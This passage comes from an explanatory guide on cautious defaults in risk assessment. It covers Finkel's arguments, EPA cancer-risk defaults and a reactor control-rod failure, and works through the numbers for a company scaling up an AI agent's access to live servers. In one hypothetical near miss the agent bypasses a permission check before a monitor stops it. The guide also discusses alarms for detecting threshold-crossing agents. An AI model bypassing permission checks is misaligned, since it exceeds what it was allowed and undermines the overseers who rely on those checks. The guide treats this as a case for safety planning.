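Finkel disputes this division of labour in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994). He argues that managers can't know what they need to be safe from until an assessor has explored the pessimistic possibilities. If they apply one standard safety factor to every best estimate, some decisions will be much more cautious than others. He also argues that best estimates involve value judgements as much as cautious ones do, because choosing a mean, a median or a most likely value implies a view about which errors matter.

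His strongest argument is that when a quantity is very uncertain, a few extreme possibilities pull the mean far above the median. Suppose a lognormal factor has a standard error of a factor of 25 in either direction. Its mean is then almost as high as its 95th percentile. If five such factors are independent, the product of their 95th percentiles is still at the 99.99th percentile, but only about 1.8 times the mean, compared with about 80 times in the earlier example, where the factors were much less uncertain. A very high percentile therefore doesn't prove that an estimate is excessive. This argument applies less well to probabilities, because they can't exceed 1.

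The two sides partly agree. Nichols and Zeckhauser want assessors to state how likely each estimate is to be correct, and Finkel wants the degree of caution chosen explicitly. For a single possible loss, such as the payments company's outage, the expected probability is enough for the break-even test, but for other decisions the mean can mislead. Finkel's example is a traveller who would rather be ten minutes early for a flight than ten minutes late. If the drive takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 50 minutes otherwise, the mean is 32 minutes, but a traveller who allows 32 will miss one flight in ten.

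An assessor can satisfy both sides by using mean values for the inputs, adding caution once at the end, and showing the estimate with and without the added caution.

### Compare the default with experience

An assessor can sometimes also check a default by comparing the failure rate it implies with what has happened. Suppose companies have made 500 comparable scale-ups with similar agents and none caused a serious outage. If the true risk per scale-up were 2%, the payments company's precautionary default, the chance of seeing no serious outages would be about 1 in 24,000. If it were 0.63%, the other default, the chance would be about 4%. Both defaults look too high, provided that the companies would have reported any outages.

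The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* also warns that an assessment may be too cautious if it finds many shortfalls in one plant when a similar or more hazardous plant has passed a valid assessment with few or none.

Excessive caution can also do hidden harm. Grabaskas (2022), in *Risk Management and Risk Aversion, from Benefit to Impediment*, argues that staff may avoid reporting problems if their organisation tolerates none. Assessors would then lack the near-miss reports they need to revise a default. The argument is conceptual, and Grabaskas acknowledges that clear data are lacking.

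### When evidence should replace a default

A default gives little protection if people can drop it at will, but they need some way to replace it when they have better evidence. *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, a 1994 work by a committee of the US National Research Council, supported the EPA's use of defaults but criticised the agency for never clearly stating what evidence would justify departing from one. Companies therefore couldn't tell what research to do, and officials could make exceptions for political reasons.

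The committee could not agree on a standard of proof for replacing a default. Finkel proposed requiring "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists", with the replacement still at the cautious end of the plausible options. He rejected "beyond a reasonable doubt" because one dissenter could block a change, and "preponderance of the evidence" because defaults might change too often. McClellan and North argued instead for using the best available science and central estimates of risk.

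Under the EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, assessors now begin by analysing the evidence about a chemical and use a default only where a gap remains. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that the EPA keep a default unless an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. It also recommended that the agency identify defaults it applies without saying so, such as treating untested chemicals as harmless.

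The 2009 test suits sudden failures better. Starting from the evidence works when there is plenty of it, but when a failure is poorly understood, a developer could cite a few reassuring tests as a reason not to use a default at all.

Political pressure on defaults has since increased. In May 2025, a US executive order on "gold standard science" directed federal agencies not to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant to the decision. Agencies must judge which assumptions are highly unlikely, so they still need criteria for departing from a default.

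#### A default that gave way

By default, the EPA assumes a chemical that causes cancer in animals can also cause it in people. In 1991, it made an exception for certain kidney tumours that several chemicals, including unleaded petrol, caused in male rats but not in female rats or other species.

Researchers traced the tumours to alpha-2u-globulin, a protein made in the male rat's liver. The chemicals or their breakdown products bind to it, the combination builds up in the kidneys, and the resulting damage leads to cancer. People don't have detectable amounts of this protein.

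The EPA limited the exception to chemicals that met every one of a list of criteria, and it could still classify such a chemical as a carcinogen if the chemical caused cancer in another way. Outside scientists reviewed and endorsed the policy. Some researchers later suggested that the protein might only carry toxic substances to the kidney, in which case other proteins could do the same in people. Finding a mechanism can therefore justify replacing a default without settling the scientific question.

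#### A default that partly survived

Methylene chloride, a solvent, causes tumours in rats and mice. The EPA first estimated the human risk by adjusting the animal results for body surface area, its usual default. For lifelong exposure to 1 microgram per cubic metre of air, this gave about 4.1 cancers per million people.

The body breaks down the solvent through two pathways, and later research suggested that the danger comes from one of them. That pathway matters mainly at high exposures, when the other is saturated, and it is less active in human tissue than in mouse tissue. The EPA used this finding to cut its estimate to about 0.47 per million. But it kept the surface-area adjustment, now to allow for people being more sensitive than animals.

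The new model also had uncertain inputs. Finkel cites government scientists who found that the EPA might have had to multiply the old figure by 1.5, instead of dividing it by 9, to keep the estimate at the 95th percentile. An assessor who replaces a cautious default with a better model should check whether the lower figure comes from new knowledge or just from less cautious inputs.

### How to revise a default for a sudden failure

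A nuclear power station in Texas shows how a revision can work. *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes how an electrical fault shut down a reactor at the South Texas Project in December 1995. All 57 control rods should have dropped fully into the core, but three stopped just above the bottom. The rods had passed a drop test before the operators returned the reactor to full power, but the test timed them only until they began to brake, and the three got stuck after that.

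Similar failures began to appear at other reactors. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design could start to buckle after exposure to radiation. They calculated that the reactor would still shut down safely with the rods slightly raised. They also agreed a programme of extra tests with the regulator and had the supplier change the design.

The operators acted without waiting for a new probability estimate. After a surprise, an assessor should likewise limit the system's use if a repeat could be serious, check similar systems, look for the cause and work out the consequences. The assessor can then revise the default to reflect the findings.

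#### What justifies a lower default

Finding the mechanism justifies a lower default if engineers can then calculate when the failure will occur or remove its cause. The new estimate should replace only the part of the default that covered this mechanism. A company that removes one reason its agent might delete records still needs a default for the reasons nobody has found.

Tests beyond the suspected threshold can also justify a lower risk estimate. If a chemical company wants to raise a reactor's pressure by 20%, it can run a test vessel at 30% above the present pressure. Similarly, the AI agent can be tested with more permissions than it will have in service, on an isolated but realistic copy of the live servers. The tests have to run long enough for delayed failures to appear.

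A validated precursor is a third reason to revise the default. Suppose the company builds an alarm that goes off before an agent crosses a threshold. The company deliberately creates ten threshold-crossing agents in a test environment, and the alarm detects all ten. The 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is about 26%. Suppose the alarm also goes off in 10% of harmless cases.

If the chance of crossing was 12.5% beforehand and the alarm stays silent, two possibilities remain:

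- The agent will cross a threshold and the alarm missed it: 0.125 × 0.26 = 0.032
- The agent will not cross one and the alarm was correctly silent: 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.788

The chance of crossing is now 0.032/(0.032 + 0.788), or about 4%. With a 5% chance of harm, the default falls from 0.63% to 0.20%, below the 0.25% at which the approval step breaks even. If the company had tested the alarm on only five agents, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 45% and the default 0.33%, so the approval step would still be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that real failures resemble the artificial ones and that someone would respond to the alarm in time.

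#### What should leave it unchanged

More clean runs under the old conditions do not justify lowering the default for the next scale-up. If the agent completes another 3,000 tasks on the test servers, the chance that live access crosses a threshold stays at 12.5%, because the company has still made only six scale-ups. The extra tasks only help confirm that the latest of those was safe.

#### What should raise it

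A near miss should raise the default even if nobody was harmed. Suppose the seventh scale-up goes ahead, the agent bypasses a permission check, and the monitor stops it. The company has now seen one crossing in seven scale-ups. Laplace's formula adds 1 to the crossings and 2 to the total, so the estimated chance of a crossing at the next scale-up is 2/9, or 22%. The monitor's success is evidence that the safeguards work, but too little to reduce the 5% chance of harm by much.

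A surprise elsewhere in the class should also prompt a revision. Suppose another company using a similar agent reports one crossing in three scale-ups. Combined with the original six, that makes one crossing in nine, which gives a chance of 2/11, or 18%. If the other company had made 20 scale-ups, the combined estimate would be 2/28, or 7%, which is lower than before the report. The assessor should therefore ask how many uneventful scale-ups there were, since companies are less likely to report those. If both agents use the same model, the assessor should assume that they share the fault until tests show otherwise.

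Every new scale-up needs its own default. If a scale-up is unlike any earlier one, the old record may not apply, and the assessor has to start again from a broader comparison group.

| New evidence | Chance of crossing a threshold at the next scale-up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 3,000 more clean tasks with the same permissions | 12.5% |
| One more uneventful scale-up | 11% |
| Silent alarm that detected ten artificial failures out of ten | 4% |
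| Near miss at the seventh scale-up | 22% |
| One crossing in three scale-ups at another company | 18% |
| A change unlike any earlier one | Set again from a broader group |

It is safer to raise a default as soon as there is credible evidence for doing so, and to lower it only after someone outside the project has reviewed the case. A mistaken increase can be expensive but is usually reversible, while people may discover a mistaken decrease only through an accident.

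### How people misuse defaults

Some defaults stay in place because nobody has the authority or the incentive to change them. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), Finkel gives the example of an agency that uses only the animal study with the highest estimate of cancer risk. A company then has almost no reason to pay for another study, because the result could raise the estimate but never lower it. A review date and a stated standard of evidence give people a reason to do the research.

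People can also choose a default to get the decision they want. A manager at the payments company who dislikes the approval step could assume a 1% chance of harm instead of 5%, which puts the estimate from Laplace's formula below the break-even point. A security team that wants a bigger budget could choose 20%. The company can make this harder by agreeing on the rule for the default before anyone calculates the break-even point, and by showing which other plausible values would change the decision.

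People can misuse a default without meaning to if they drop the label that marks it as one. Someone copies 12.5% into a summary, a colleague puts it in a presentation, and a year later readers mistake it for a measured failure rate. People can also misstate how cautious a default is. Finkel says the EPA has tended to imply that its risk estimates are 95th-percentile bounds, when some of them combine several such bounds and may be more cautious than that.

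Wortman and Kee would object to the number even with its label. They argue that nobody can quantify the probability of a failure whose mechanism hasn't been discovered, and that engineers should rely on safety margins and several layers of protection. This is a good reason not to present a default as a measurement, but it doesn't settle whether the payments company should buy the approval step.

### What to record with each default

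A short record should stay with the number wherever people use it. For the payments company, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Default, not a measurement |
| Hazard | The agent gains access to live servers, crosses a threshold and causes an outage of more than four hours |
| Value | 0.63% for this scale-up |
| Basis | Laplace's formula for six uneventful scale-ups (12.5%), times an assumed 5% chance of harm |
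| Weakest input | The 5%, which has no data behind it |
| Caution | None added; 2% if the 95% upper bound replaces Laplace's formula |
| Decision affected | Human approval of changes, worthwhile above 0.25% |
| Reasons to lower it | A known and corrected mechanism, realistic tests with wider permissions, or a validated alarm |
| Reasons to raise it | A near miss, or a surprise in a similar agent |
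| Owner and review | A named person, with a review before the next scale-up or within six months, whichever comes first |
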